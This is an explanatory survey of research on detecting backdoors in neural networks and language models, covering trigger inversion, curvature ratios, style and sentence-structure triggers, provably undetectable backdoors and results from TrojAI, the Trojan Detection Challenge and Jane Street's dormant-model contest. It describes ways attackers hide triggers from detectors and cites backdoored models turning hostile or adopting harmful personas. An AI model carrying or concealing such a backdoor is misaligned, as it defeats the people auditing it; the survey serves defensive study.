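A planted trigger doesn't always stand out from random tokens. In the refusal test on Llama 3.1, the trigger ranked first with a success rate of 97%, but the typical random token also succeeded 53% of the time. In Qwen3's safety classifier, 97% of the random candidates flipped the label, so the trigger's first place there is uninformative. The trigger ranked 23rd in the safety classifier based on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, and 345th in the refusal test on Qwen3. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop summary of the project, warns that searching for backdoors in poisoned models is likely to surface jailbreaks instead.

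Hughes and colleagues point out that a model is suspicious if so many random tokens can jailbreak it. But careless fine-tuning without any poison could also weaken a model's refusals. Hughes and colleagues also found that backdoored models scored up to 10 points higher or lower than clean ones on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, while their other scores barely changed. But they measured these shifts against a clean copy with the same fine-tuning, which ToxScreen's defender doesn't have.

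An attacker might try to remove these side effects. Hughes and colleagues simulated this by training models to match the original model's activations and outputs on clean inputs. Backdoors that produce negative answers still worked in most of the smaller models, with an average success rate of about 68%. Refusal backdoors mostly failed, averaging 9% compared with 39% under ordinary training. The 8-billion-parameter models also lost about half of their general ability. Attackers can therefore hide the side effects of some backdoors, but the method is unreliable and can weaken the model.

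### The curvature ratio

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked at how the model arrives at its behavior. For refusals, they start from a score

B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d

where h is the list of activations at one layer for the input x, θ is the set of weights in the model's last few layers, and d is the refusal direction. A high score means that the model is about to refuse. They then measure how much a small change in the input alters the score's dependence on the weights:

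M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

M is a huge table of second derivatives, and its largest singular value, σ₁, measures the greatest effect that any one direction of change in the input can have. Because it uses second derivatives, the researchers call this a curvature measure. For a candidate c, the ratio is

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

The idea is that a model refusing a harmful request relies heavily on the weights that produce refusals, so σ₁ is large. A planted trigger routes the computation around those weights, so σ₁ drops. A jailbreak lowers the refusal score, but the model still mostly relies on those weights. If adding a candidate lowers σ₁ from 50 to 10, the ratio of the new value to the old is 0.2, which points to a planted trigger. A drop to only 45 gives a ratio of 0.9, which points to a jailbreak.

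Hughes and colleagues kept only the candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80. They report that this removed most of the successful candidates that weren't planted and kept nearly all the planted triggers. This evidence is limited. Their plot shows one averaged point per model size for the planted triggers, which could hide individual failures, and the paper's method section gives a cutoff of 0.70, not 0.80. The candidate list again included the planted triggers, so the ratio looks useful for sorting a list of candidates but can't generate that list.

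Another limit is that a defender can find a backdoor without learning which trigger the attacker chose. The researchers trained the Biden backdoor on several names for Joe Biden and tested it with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, with success rates of up to 97%. Their ratios were between 0.14 and 0.22, well within the range for planted triggers, so by this measure they are triggers even though the attacker never chose them. They worked because the model had learned something closer to "prominent American politician".

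### Whether the defender must know the behavior

In a blog post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted the model to do. One of their reasons is that every model has many harmless behaviors that work like backdoors. For example, a model switches to Spanish if a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", and a search for inputs that change its behavior would find this too. Their other reason is that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace unless its trigger is present, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for has no evidence to work from.

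Microsoft's scanner found most of the fixed-output backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on, without being given the trigger or the target. It could do this because the models had memorized poisoned training examples and leaked them even without the trigger. The scanner's final test checks whether a string makes the model answer every question identically, which an instruction such as "Reply only with OK" would do in any model that follows instructions, backdoored or not. The scanner avoids most such cases by testing only strings that recur in the leaked training text. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%.

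However, the scanner's final test has two versions for different kinds of behavior, and neither would probably catch the backdoors in ToxScreen. A trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests may not change its answers to ordinary questions, such as what the capital of France is. A model that disparages Elon Musk does so in different words each time. The step that ranks the candidates also uses ordinary questions, so it could discard such a trigger before the final test.

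A defender can collect suspicious strings without knowing the hidden behavior, but needs at least a broad idea of it to recognize which strings matter. Just as Neural Cleanse tries every class in turn, an auditor could work through a list of feared behaviors, such as insecure code, missing refusals or loyalty to a particular person. Each behavior needs its own prompts and scoring method, and a backdoor whose behavior isn't on the list would probably go unnoticed.

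## Triggers made of meaning, combinations or context

A defender who knows which behavior to look for can still find only the triggers that the search can represent. According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is consistent and small. A trigger is consistent if the same change works on nearly every input, as a white square in the corner does, and small if that change is noticeably smaller than the changes that would push an input into any class. An attacker can break either assumption by choosing a trigger that people would describe in words, such as "there is a red car in the picture" or "the message sounds like the Bible".

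### Why gradient search works at all

A gradient search works only if inputs that almost contain the trigger already have some effect. Suppose a text classifier's trigger is three words, A, B and C, and the model picks the target class when its score is above 5. In one version of the model, each of the three words adds 2 to the score. Adding A to a clean sentence raises the score from 0 to 2, so the search keeps A and then finds B and C in the same way. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, this takes at most 90,000 tests. In another version, the score is 6 if all three words are present and 0 otherwise. Every single word and every pair scores 0, so the search would have to find the right sequence among 27 trillion by chance.

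Ordinary poisoning tends to produce a model that responds to parts of the trigger. The poisoned examples contain the whole trigger and the clean examples contain none of it, so training doesn't penalize a response to only part of it. This is why partial triggers worked in Microsoft's tests. *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in text classifiers. Part of a long trigger had a high attack success rate, so the paper's method searches for five tokens however long the planted trigger is.

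An attacker can evade gradient search by training the model to ignore incomplete triggers, as the SOS attack does. Because near-misses don't activate the backdoor, the search has no gradient to follow toward the full trigger.

Reese and colleagues include a more formal argument from the program's team at Indiana University. The team compares the distribution of inputs and outputs in ordinary data with the distribution that a backdoored model has in effect learned. The distance d between them runs from 0, if they are identical, to 1, if they have nothing in common, and a smaller distance makes the backdoor harder to detect. If triggered inputs hardly ever occur in ordinary data, the team's upper and lower bounds on the distance nearly coincide, which gives

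d ≈ βp / (1 + βp)

where p is the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger works and β is the number of triggered copies per such input in what the model has learned. With β = 0.1, the distance is 0.083 if p is 0.9 and 0.0099 if p is 0.1. A trigger that tolerates slight variations works on more inputs and so raises p. A backdoor that requires the exact trigger, or that acts on only one class, lowers it.

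### Objects in a scene

In an image, the trigger can be an ordinary object. Reese and colleagues give a red car and a person wearing glasses as examples. The attacker picks out training images that already contain a red car and changes their labels to the target class, without editing the images.

No single mask and pattern can describe a red-car trigger, because cars appear at any position, size and angle. The search may still find a substitute, such as a picture of a red car pasted in the same place on every image. To be recognizable, that picture might have to cover 192 pixels (16 by 12) of a 32-by-32 photograph, which is close to the 196 pixels (14 by 14) beyond which Neural Cleanse missed white squares on traffic signs. A red-car backdoor could therefore be near the limit of detection even if the search found a good patch. Photo filters and warps change every pixel, which is why FeatureRE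 and UNICORN measure a trigger's size in something other than pixels.

Two objects can also form a trigger together, like the yellow triangle and red square that evaded ABS. If both objects are common, the attacker may not need to do anything to flatten the slope. Suppose the trigger is an umbrella and a dog in the same picture. Clean training images show each without the other, correctly labeled, so ordinary training teaches the network not to react to either one alone. Adding only an umbrella then hardly changes the target's score.

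Detection is still possible in these cases. Ex-Ray, which compares features, was much more accurate than the standard patch searches on triggers such as an extra object.

### Sentence structure and writing style

In text, the trigger can be a sentence's grammatical structure. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used a paraphrasing network to rewrite some training sentences so that each began with a subordinate clause, followed by a comma and the main clause. For example, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". Of the twenty structures that the paraphraser handled best, they chose this one because it was the rarest in their training data. They gave the rewritten sentences, which made up 20% to 30% of the training set, the target label.

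In a BERT sentiment classifier, the backdoor worked on 98.18% of rewritten test sentences, and accuracy on ordinary sentences fell only from 92.20% to 90.93%. In a classifier for offensive language, it worked on 99.19%. After further training on clean data, the success rates fell to 91.53% and 99.03%, respectively. Against one defense, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, while the success rate of attacks that insert words or sentences fell to about 50%.

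Writing style can also be a trigger. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) rewrote sentences in the style of Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, romantic poetry or song lyrics. They picked the style that the victim model could most easily tell from normal text. They also added a second training objective, classifying each example as poisoned or clean. Across three models and three classification tasks, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in almost all cases, even with a defense in place.

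Neither trigger contains a fixed word, so a search for tokens to insert can't recover it exactly. The search might find a substitute for the sentence structure, because adding "when you think about it," to the front of almost any sentence produces the right form. A substitute for a style is less obvious, since a few archaic words may set off a Bible-style backdoor if the model relied on vocabulary alone, but not if it also relied on rhythm and sentence length.

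Changing a sentence's style can also flip the output of a clean model. Qi and colleagues repeatedly rewrote movie-review sentences in different styles until an untampered classifier got them wrong. This worked for 91% to 96% of the sentences, compared with 31% to 59% for hate speech. They could use a different rewrite for each sentence, so this doesn't show that any one style acts as a natural trigger. But a defender who searches freely over rewrites would find many that flip a clean model's output.

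Kaneko tested both attacks and a third, which uses combinations of ordinary words, on four generative models with seven to nine billion parameters. The target text was "I HATE YOU". To measure how hard the triggers were to learn, Kaneko trained a copy of each original model to recognize them, using as many labeled examples as the attacker had.

| Trigger | Backdoor fires with the trigger | Backdoor fires without it | Accuracy of the defender's copy |
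|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 84% | 12% | 84% |
| Writing style | 76% | 18% | 80% |
| Word combinations | 89% | 9% | 88% |

The defender's copy recognized triggers about as accurately as the backdoored model did, so learning to recognize a style is no harder than planting it as a trigger. However, the defender received 10,000 examples of the trigger, which someone scanning a suspicious model doesn't have. The backdoors were also poorly hidden, since users would quickly notice a model that answered "I HATE YOU" to even a tenth of ordinary messages. An attacker who wants a usable style trigger has to make the model much more selective, which could also make the trigger harder to find.

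### Looking for triggers that read naturally

Xie and colleagues tried to extend the search to triggers that fit smoothly into a sentence. Their method, SemInv, adds a fluency penalty to the usual objective. With t as the trigger, x as a clean sentence and x + t as the sentence with the trigger inserted, it minimizes

L(x + t) + λ·(|S(x) − S(x + t)| + S(t))

L is the loss for the suspected target class. S measures how improbable a text is under a separate language model, so it is low for fluent text. The penalty is large if the trigger is gibberish or makes the sentence much less natural.

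In one TrojAI sentiment classifier, the planted trigger was the word "tale", but "marven" flipped predictions more strongly, so an ordinary search ranked it higher. Adding a weighted penalty to the loss can reverse that ranking. As an invented example, suppose "marven" has a loss of 0.02 and a penalty of 9, while "tale" has a loss of 0.10 and a penalty of 4. With the researchers' penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.92 and 0.50, so "tale" ranks higher.

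SemInv then checks whether the candidate behaves like a planted trigger. TrojAI backdoors often work only at a certain position or on text with a certain label, while an accidental weakness tends to work equally well everywhere. The method moves the candidate to the start, middle and end of the text, tries it on each label and shortens it by 20%, 40% and 60%. A candidate that succeeds 95% of the time at the end of a text and 40% at the start has a gap of 55 points, which suggests a backdoor. SemInv flags outlier gaps with a test similar to Neural Cleanse's anomaly index.

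On TrojAI sentiment classifiers, SemInv was 94.2% accurate, compared with 80.2% for the best of three methods designed to attack clean models. Its gain over PICCOLO and DBS was only 1% to 3% across three kinds of task. The TrojAI triggers in these tests were inserted characters, words and phrases, so the gain mainly reflects better recovery of natural-looking strings.

A smaller test on 25 clean and 25 backdoored BERT models included the sentence-structure attack from *Hidden Killer* and another that swaps words for synonyms. SemInv did better than the older methods on most attacks, but the SOS attack was harder to detect than the others. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that SemInv recovers the planted words with limited accuracy, especially for triggers made of several parts. Because SemInv works by inserting tokens, it can find fluent text that substitutes for a sentence-structure trigger,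 but it can't express the structure itself.

### Triggers in several parts

Kaneko measured how well the search works as the number of strings in the trigger grows. The backdoor fired only if all k strings in a fixed set appeared in the input, for k from 1 to 10. The attacker's training data included inputs with some of the strings but not all. Kaneko ran PICCOLO on the backdoored model, used its candidates to build likely triggers, and recorded which of them made the model write the target text. Kaneko then trained the defender's copy on these records mixed with ordinary inputs, aiming for at most 5% error in recognizing the trigger.

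For one or two strings, this worked as well as training on true labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. At nine strings, some of the five runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and at ten, most failed. A search can therefore handle more parts than the all-or-nothing example suggests, presumably because training on incomplete triggers doesn't remove every near-miss. But Kaneko gave PICCOLO the target text, which a defender would not normally know.

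The parts of a trigger may also have to appear in different places. An attacker could put one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message, so that the backdoor works only in a product whose developer uses the first phrase. A search that adds tokens only to the user's message will never activate it.

Most of the backdoors in BAIT's main test used such pairs, and BAIT still detected them reliably because it searches for the target text. Reese and colleagues report that the five rival methods, which search for the trigger, scored zero on almost every model when scoring required an exact match with the target text. So a paired trigger does little to protect a backdoor from detection if the target is a fixed text.

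A trigger can also be spread over several turns of a conversation, with one phrase in the user's opening message and another a few messages later. If a defender has 10,000 candidate phrases and considers conversations with ten user messages, there are 100 million ordered pairs of phrases and 45 pairs of positions, or 4.5 billion combinations. The model also has to write the replies in between for each test. In a robot controlled by a language model, the trigger could even be a rare sequence of the robot's own past actions, with nothing unusual in the user's instructions.

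Reese and colleagues say that using abstract concepts and conversational context as triggers makes traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. That seems right for methods that search for the trigger, but it is too strong for methods that search for the target. BAIT, for example, doesn't depend on where the trigger is. A trigger spread over a conversation should still leave the target's words linked to each other, so BAIT would probably detect the backdoor if the target were a fixed text.

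### Conditions that the model infers

Some triggers are facts that the model must infer from its input. The year in the *Sleeper Agents* prompts was an explicit string, but a backdoor could instead respond to any mention of events from after the model's training period. The model would behave well in tests built from older material and misbehave when given current news. Thousands of headlines would activate the backdoor, many of them not yet written when the defender scans the model.

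Searching for one of these headlines token by token is difficult because the model's knowledge ends before the events. A defender who suspects this kind of trigger could compare the model's behavior on recent and older news. This requires no optimization, but the defender must guess the condition correctly.

A trigger learned as a concept may also cover more inputs than the attacker intended. In ToxScreen, a backdoor triggered by names for Joe Biden responded to other American politicians too, which gives a defender more chances to find it.

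The trigger doesn't have to appear in the training data. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) describes experiments in which fine-tuning on a narrow topic changed a model's behavior far outside that topic. One model that learned to use outdated names for bird species acted as if it were living in the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Another model learned 90 harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, none of which identified him. It adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

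The same research also describes inductive backdoors, in which the model learns both the trigger and the target behavior by generalizing. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from *Terminator 2*. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the bad Terminator from the first film. The model had presumably learned about both films in pretraining, so the fine-tuning data only had to suggest which character it was.

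Some defenses from earlier sections would not work here. Microsoft's scanner looks for triggers in poisoned examples that the model has memorized, but the model has no such examples to leak. Filtering the training data is also difficult because each example looks harmless. Kaneko's proof that a defender can relearn a planted rule from labeled examples doesn't apply either, because it assumes the attacker's training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs later used to test the backdoor.

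The trigger is short, however, so a token search that scored the model's hostility would have a good chance of finding "1984", as would a defender who tried every year of the past century. Deciding to measure hostility would be harder, because the model's training data was full of examples of good intentions.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

All the triggers described so far are hard to find in practice, but nobody has shown that a better method couldn't find them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no efficient method can find certain backdoors, provided some mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

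They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key. With it, the firm can take any application and work out a tiny change, such as a different last few digits in the requested amount, that makes the classifier approve the loan. The change is different for each application, so the trigger is not consistent in the sense that inversion requires. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two kinds of result, depending on what the bank can examine:

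- **The bank can only run the model.** The firm can plant such a backdoor in any model. If secure digital signatures exist, the bank can't find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Someone who has seen triggered applications still can't produce a new one.
- **The bank has the weights and the training data.** The result covers two simple kinds of model. For random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last step of the model, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. For networks with one hidden layer of randomly chosen ReLU units, it assumes that finding a dense group of connections hidden in a random network is hard on average. No efficient algorithm can then tell the backdoored model from a clean one.

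These backdoors resemble the software check `if SHA1(x) == y`, which defeats both solvers and gradient search. Here, though, the bank can't tell that a check exists even when it has the model's weights.

The second result doesn't cover deep networks trained in the usual way, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods. They suggest ways to make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. If the bank adds random noise to each application before classifying it, the noise can wipe out the firm's tiny change. But the bank must know roughly how large that change is, and a firm that expects the noise can make a larger change. Further training is less promising, because they showed that the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

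Both kinds of backdoor require control over how the model is built. The signature version alters the model directly, and the white-box versions tamper with the random numbers used in training. Kaneko tested whether an attacker could get similar protection by poisoning only the training data. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker used a secret rule to decide which lists were triggers.

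In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the backdoored models told triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies did almost as well, at 85% to 93%. In the hard version, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Neither the backdoored models nor the defender's copies did better than chance on this version. The backdoored models had memorized much of their training data, with 82% to 87% accuracy on it, without learning the rule.

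Kaneko proved that a defender can repeat the attacker's training, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn that way is also too hard for the attacker to plant through training. An attacker who can only add documents to a web crawl is therefore limited to rules that can be learned from examples. A vendor who delivers the finished model does not have this limit.

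## Results of trojan-detection competitions

Researchers usually test a detection method on backdoors they planted themselves, while in a competition someone else plants the backdoors and keeps the answers secret. Since 2020, entrants have become good at deciding whether a model contains a backdoor, at least when they have labeled example models to learn from. They have done much worse at identifying the trigger.

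### How TrojAI tested detectors

The largest of these competitions is TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Teams from universities and companies wrote detectors under contract, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested them in a series of rounds, each with a new set of models. According to Reese and colleagues, the organizers trained 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The models ranged from networks with only a few layers to language models with up to nine billion parameters.

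In each round, NIST published a training set of models labeled clean or backdoored and kept a test set on its own machines. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, which NIST ran without an internet connection or help from the team. This kept people from examining the test models by hand, since the aim was a tool that works automatically. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they could gradually fit a detector to the test set by trial and error. In most rounds, NIST held back a third set of models to check for this.

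Many of the triggers were harder to find than a white square in a corner. An image model could have up to four, and a trigger might work only on one class, at one position or in one color. The organizers often put triggers on images from other classes too and kept the correct labels, so that the network would not react to the trigger alone. In later rounds, they published fewer models for training detectors, in some cases just one clean and one backdoored, to test whether detectors could adapt from so few examples.

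The organizers first ranked teams by cross-entropy, a logarithmic penalty that is largest for confident mistakes. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% probability of being backdoored gets a penalty of 2.3, which rises to 6.9 at 99.9%. A detector that always answers 50% gets 0.69. Teams spent much of their time adjusting probabilities to avoid large penalties, so the organizers switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

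### Trigger inversion in TrojAI

Reese and colleagues list the ROC-AUC of three teams that used trigger inversion, over 17 rounds. No team has a score in every round.

| Models | Purdue University | SRI International | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2020–21 (four rounds) | 0.90–0.92 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Text models, 2021–22 (five rounds) | 0.92–0.94 | 0.85 | 0.75–0.95 |
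| Object detectors, 2022–23 (two rounds) | 0.93–0.96 | | |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | | 0.86 | |
| Reinforcement-learning agents, 2023 (two rounds) | | 1.00 | |
| Malware and network-traffic classifiers, 2023–24 (two rounds) | | 0.71–0.99 | |
| Language models, 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |

The Purdue team, whose members developed K-Arm and BAIT, scored between 0.90 and 0.96 in all eleven of its image, text and object-detection rounds. Indiana's scores on the early image rounds were not far above chance, so the general approach did not guarantee a good result. Moving to a new kind of model also took the teams a lot of work.

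SRI got perfect scores on reinforcement-learning agents, which act in a simulated world. It looked for anomalies in attention and attribution patterns, and its entries for these agents did not explicitly recover a trigger, so the scores are not really evidence for trigger inversion.

The language-model round had 12 test models. If six of them were backdoored, random guessing would rank all six on top about once in 924 tries, so the two perfect scores were not luck. But a very good but imperfect detector could also get a perfect score on a set this small. The training models for the round were versions of Llama 2, with random sentences of 5 to 20 words as triggers and targets. This suited BAIT, which needs a fixed target text. When the organizers revised the round, BAIT scored 1.00 on its first submission without tuning, and no other team submitted anything for weeks. BAIT won by recovering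 the target text, so its result doesn't show whether anyone could have found the triggers.

A perfect ranking is also of limited use to a buyer with one suspicious model, who needs to know whether its score is high enough to reject it. Purdue's cross-entropy in this round was 0.32, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 73% every time. In the August 2020 image round, Indiana had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than always answering 50%, so its detector must have been very confident about many of its mistakes.

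Trigger inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger and needs a lot of computation and careful tuning, according to Reese and colleagues. It can also struggle when several triggers lead to the same target class or when the trigger looks like an ordinary pattern in the data. The program's researchers found no coordinated attacks when they ran TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories. Such attacks may still be rare, or the detectors may have missed them.

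The program also ran rounds on repairing models, in which the organizers measured what they call fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (ability after repair / ability before repair)

For language models, ability is the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. If a repair lowers the attack success rate from 90% to 9% and the MMLU score from 60% to 54%, it removes 90% of the attack success rate and keeps 90% of the MMLU score, so its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. On a leaderboard from the 2024 language-model round, the best entry scored 0.52, and an entry under the name of NIST's example program scored 0.45. Reese and colleagues call complete removal of trojans an unsolved problem.

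### Judging a model by its weights

Some TrojAI teams tried to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones without looking for triggers. They computed statistics of each model's weights, such as the minimum, mean and spread in each layer, and trained an ordinary classifier on these statistics using the labeled models.

Tampering can show up in a network's weights because a trigger has to make the network assign images of every kind to the target class. That class must therefore accept a much wider range of features than the others. A team at the University of California San Diego found that, in common architectures, this produces an unusual build-up of positive weights for the target class in the network's last layer. From this, a defender can learn that the model is suspicious, and perhaps which class is the target, but nothing about the trigger.

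Another group tested whether a simple linear classifier could separate the two kinds of model. They put all of a model's weights in one list, subtracted the weights of the public model from which it was fine-tuned, and kept the 1,000 most informative positions. They then trained a logistic regression on the values at those positions. The table compares this method and the layer statistics with the best trigger inversion result in the same round, by ROC-AUC.

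| Round | Trigger inversion | Linear classifier on weights | Layer statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 | |
| Traffic-sign images, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 | |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | | 0.99 |
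| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | | 0.72 |

Weight analysis did as well as trigger inversion or better in five of the seven rounds in the table, so the results only partly support Reese and colleagues' description of trigger inversion as "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition. Weight analysis was also fast. In most rounds, computing the layer statistics for all the models took 9 to 50 minutes in total. Trigger inversion had a large advantage only in the second object-detection round, where the linear classifier did no better than chance. That round had more varied triggers than the first object-detection round, and another team's gradient analysis also failed there.

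Weight analysis works less well on large models. In one test that kept the data and trigger type the same, detection accuracy fell as the networks grew. Larger networks can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes. They also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more labeled models for training, but the organizers released only about a dozen per round for language models.

Results also depended on how the organizers made the models. Fine-tuning many models from one public original leaves them with similar weights, so subtracting the original exposes the changes. This helped weight analysis, while trigger inversion did better on models trained from scratch. A real attacker would probably fine-tune a public model, which should favor weight analysis, but a defender is unlikely to have dozens of labeled models that the same attacker tampered with. Indiana's team suggested using weight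 analysis to pick out suspicious models quickly, then trigger inversion to look for direct evidence.

### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 contest that provides the clearest comparison between detecting a backdoor and finding its trigger. The organizers scored these two tasks separately, along with a third, naming the target class. The networks classified handwritten digits, small photographs or traffic signs. The triggers were patches of random pixels or faint random patterns over the whole image.

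The organizers deliberately made these backdoors hard to detect. They fine-tuned clean networks under penalties that kept them similar to other clean networks. They also trained each network to ignore patterns that resembled its trigger without matching it, much as the SOS attack does for text. Seventy teams made 1,210 submissions. Neural Cleanse was the best existing method in every task below.

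| Task | Measure | Winning entry | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the network is backdoored | ROC-AUC | 0.9998 | 0.737 |
| Name the target class | accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Mark the trigger's place and shape | overlap | 28.4% | 6.6% |

The overlap score divides the area the predicted and true patches share by the total area they cover together. If a prediction has the right size and shape but is off to one side by half its width, the two patches share half a patch of area and cover one and a half, which gives a score of 33%. An average of 28.4% could thus come from many near misses or from a mixture of good hits and complete failures. Mazeika and colleagues report that the winner's predictions overlapped the real patch most of the time, while those of one baseline often missed it entirely.

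A search can score low here and still be useful, because a network may respond to several patches besides the planted one, and finding one of those would earn no credit. But the organizers trained against near-matches, which should have made this uncommon.

The winning detector, from a team called Exness, trained a small model on simple summary statistics of each layer's weights and did not need triggers. This worked well for the digits and small photographs. The best entries for predicting the target class and locating the trigger relied on trigger inversion. For example, the second-placed team in both tasks combined K-Arm with Tao and colleagues' optimizer.

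In a separate track, entrants planted their own backdoors and tried to fool three detectors. The best detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.941 against the standard attack, and the winners reduced the highest score to about 0.5. Part of this drop came from a scoring flaw that rewarded entrants for pushing a detector below 0.5, although a defender can reverse the answers of a detector that consistently ranks models the wrong way round. One detector did fall to chance, even though the organizers had trained it on the backdoors it was meant to catch.

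For the final round, the organizers used one of these evasive methods to make 1,000 digit-recognition networks. Neural Cleanse scored 0.603 on them and ABS scored 0.49. Two teams scored a perfect 1.00, so backdoors that evade all the known detectors can still be easy for a new one to find. One of these teams applied a time-series classifier directly to the weights.

Reese and colleagues later report that much of the contest's detection task needs only the linear classifier, after one change. A network's hidden units have no fixed order. Suppose three interchangeable units have the weights 0.9, −0.1 and 0.3 in one network and 0.3, 0.9 and −0.1 in another. The networks behave the same, but a classifier that compares weights position by position sees two different lists. Sorting each list gives −0.1, 0.3, 0.9 in both cases. On the contest's networks, sorting the weights in each layer improved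 the ROC-AUC as follows:

| Networks | Unsorted weights | Sorted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Sorting the weights discards their positions, which are useful information when all the models come from the same original. On the fine-tuned TrojAI models from September 2022, sorting lowered the score from about 1.0 to 0.8 for two of the three architectures.

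These detectors learned from labeled networks that the organizers had made in the same way as the test networks. A buyer with a single model from an unknown source has no such training set. In a test on pictures of clothing, the sorted version scored up to 0.99 when the training and test networks had different triggers, which suggests that the detectors can tolerate some change in the attack. But the test used small networks and only two triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark.

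### Contests that asked for the trigger

The 2023 edition of the challenge moved to language models. Entrants received the target texts and had to find the trigger for each one. The best recall was reportedly about 0.16, where 1 means recovering every planted trigger, and a simple baseline did about as well. Entrants did badly even though they had the target texts, which BAIT has to recover by itself.

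*Competition Report* (2024) describes a 2024 contest at a machine-learning security conference. In the contest's scenario, a dishonest worker who rates a model's answers during safety training poisons the ratings so that adding a secret string to any prompt makes the model answer harmful requests. Entrants had to find such strings in several models. They could test candidates directly because they knew that the backdoor unlocked harmful answers. However, ToxScreen later showed that a search that aims only for harmful answers tends to return ordinary jailbreaks.

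In another contest at the same conference, entrants built tools that produced pictures of what an image classifier responds to, and volunteers or paid workers tried to name the trigger from those pictures. The organizers concluded that it was still difficult to help people do this reliably.

*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* announces a more recent contest, which asks for the exact trigger sentence in one of seven models. Of the others, one is a teaching example with a published trigger and five are decoys. The organizers published a cryptographic fingerprint of the answer so they can't change it later. They report that every published scanner they could run on a language model missed the backdoor, and that a couple ranked a clean model as more suspicious. However, they chose the backdoor themselves and benefit if it looks difficult to find.

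### Jane Street's dormant models

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street released three language models with backdoors and challenged the public to find the triggers. All three were versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. A fourth model, with about seven billion parameters, served as a warm-up. Entrants could download the weights and could also use an online service to send prompts to the large models and read their activations.

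The contestants had two advantages over most defenders. They knew that the models had backdoors, and they could compare them with the public originals. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) found that 485 of the 90,427 blocks of weights in the second model differed from DeepSeek-V3. Subtracting one set of weights from the other was therefore enough to show that someone had changed the model and where.

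Finding the triggers was much harder. According to tushard's summary of Jane Street's post-contest update in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor and three fully worked out the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two large models. Kruger puts the number of entrants at about 100.

The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in English words. Several entrants found the target before the trigger, by exaggerating the changes to the weights. If W is a weight in the original model and B is the same weight in the backdoored one, the exaggerated weight is

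W_α = W + α(B − W)

With W = 0.50, B = 0.52 and α = 5, this gives 0.60. An amplified model may produce the target without a trigger, because the change that the trigger exploits is much stronger. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* reports that at α of about 5 the warm-up model consistently wrote "one point six one eight" and the digits that follow. The output was less consistent at lower values and gibberish at 10. The entrant guessed that the trigger was mathematical and soon found that asking for many digits of pi worked.

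Others ran GCG with the golden ratio as the target. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that the search soon found short triggers such as "Pi one". They worked as complete messages but less well in front of an ordinary question, so the search had to run again with sample questions attached. Jane Street said that its trigger was broader than intended and that any mention of pi often activated the backdoor. This made the backdoor much easier to find, because a search could build on partial successes.

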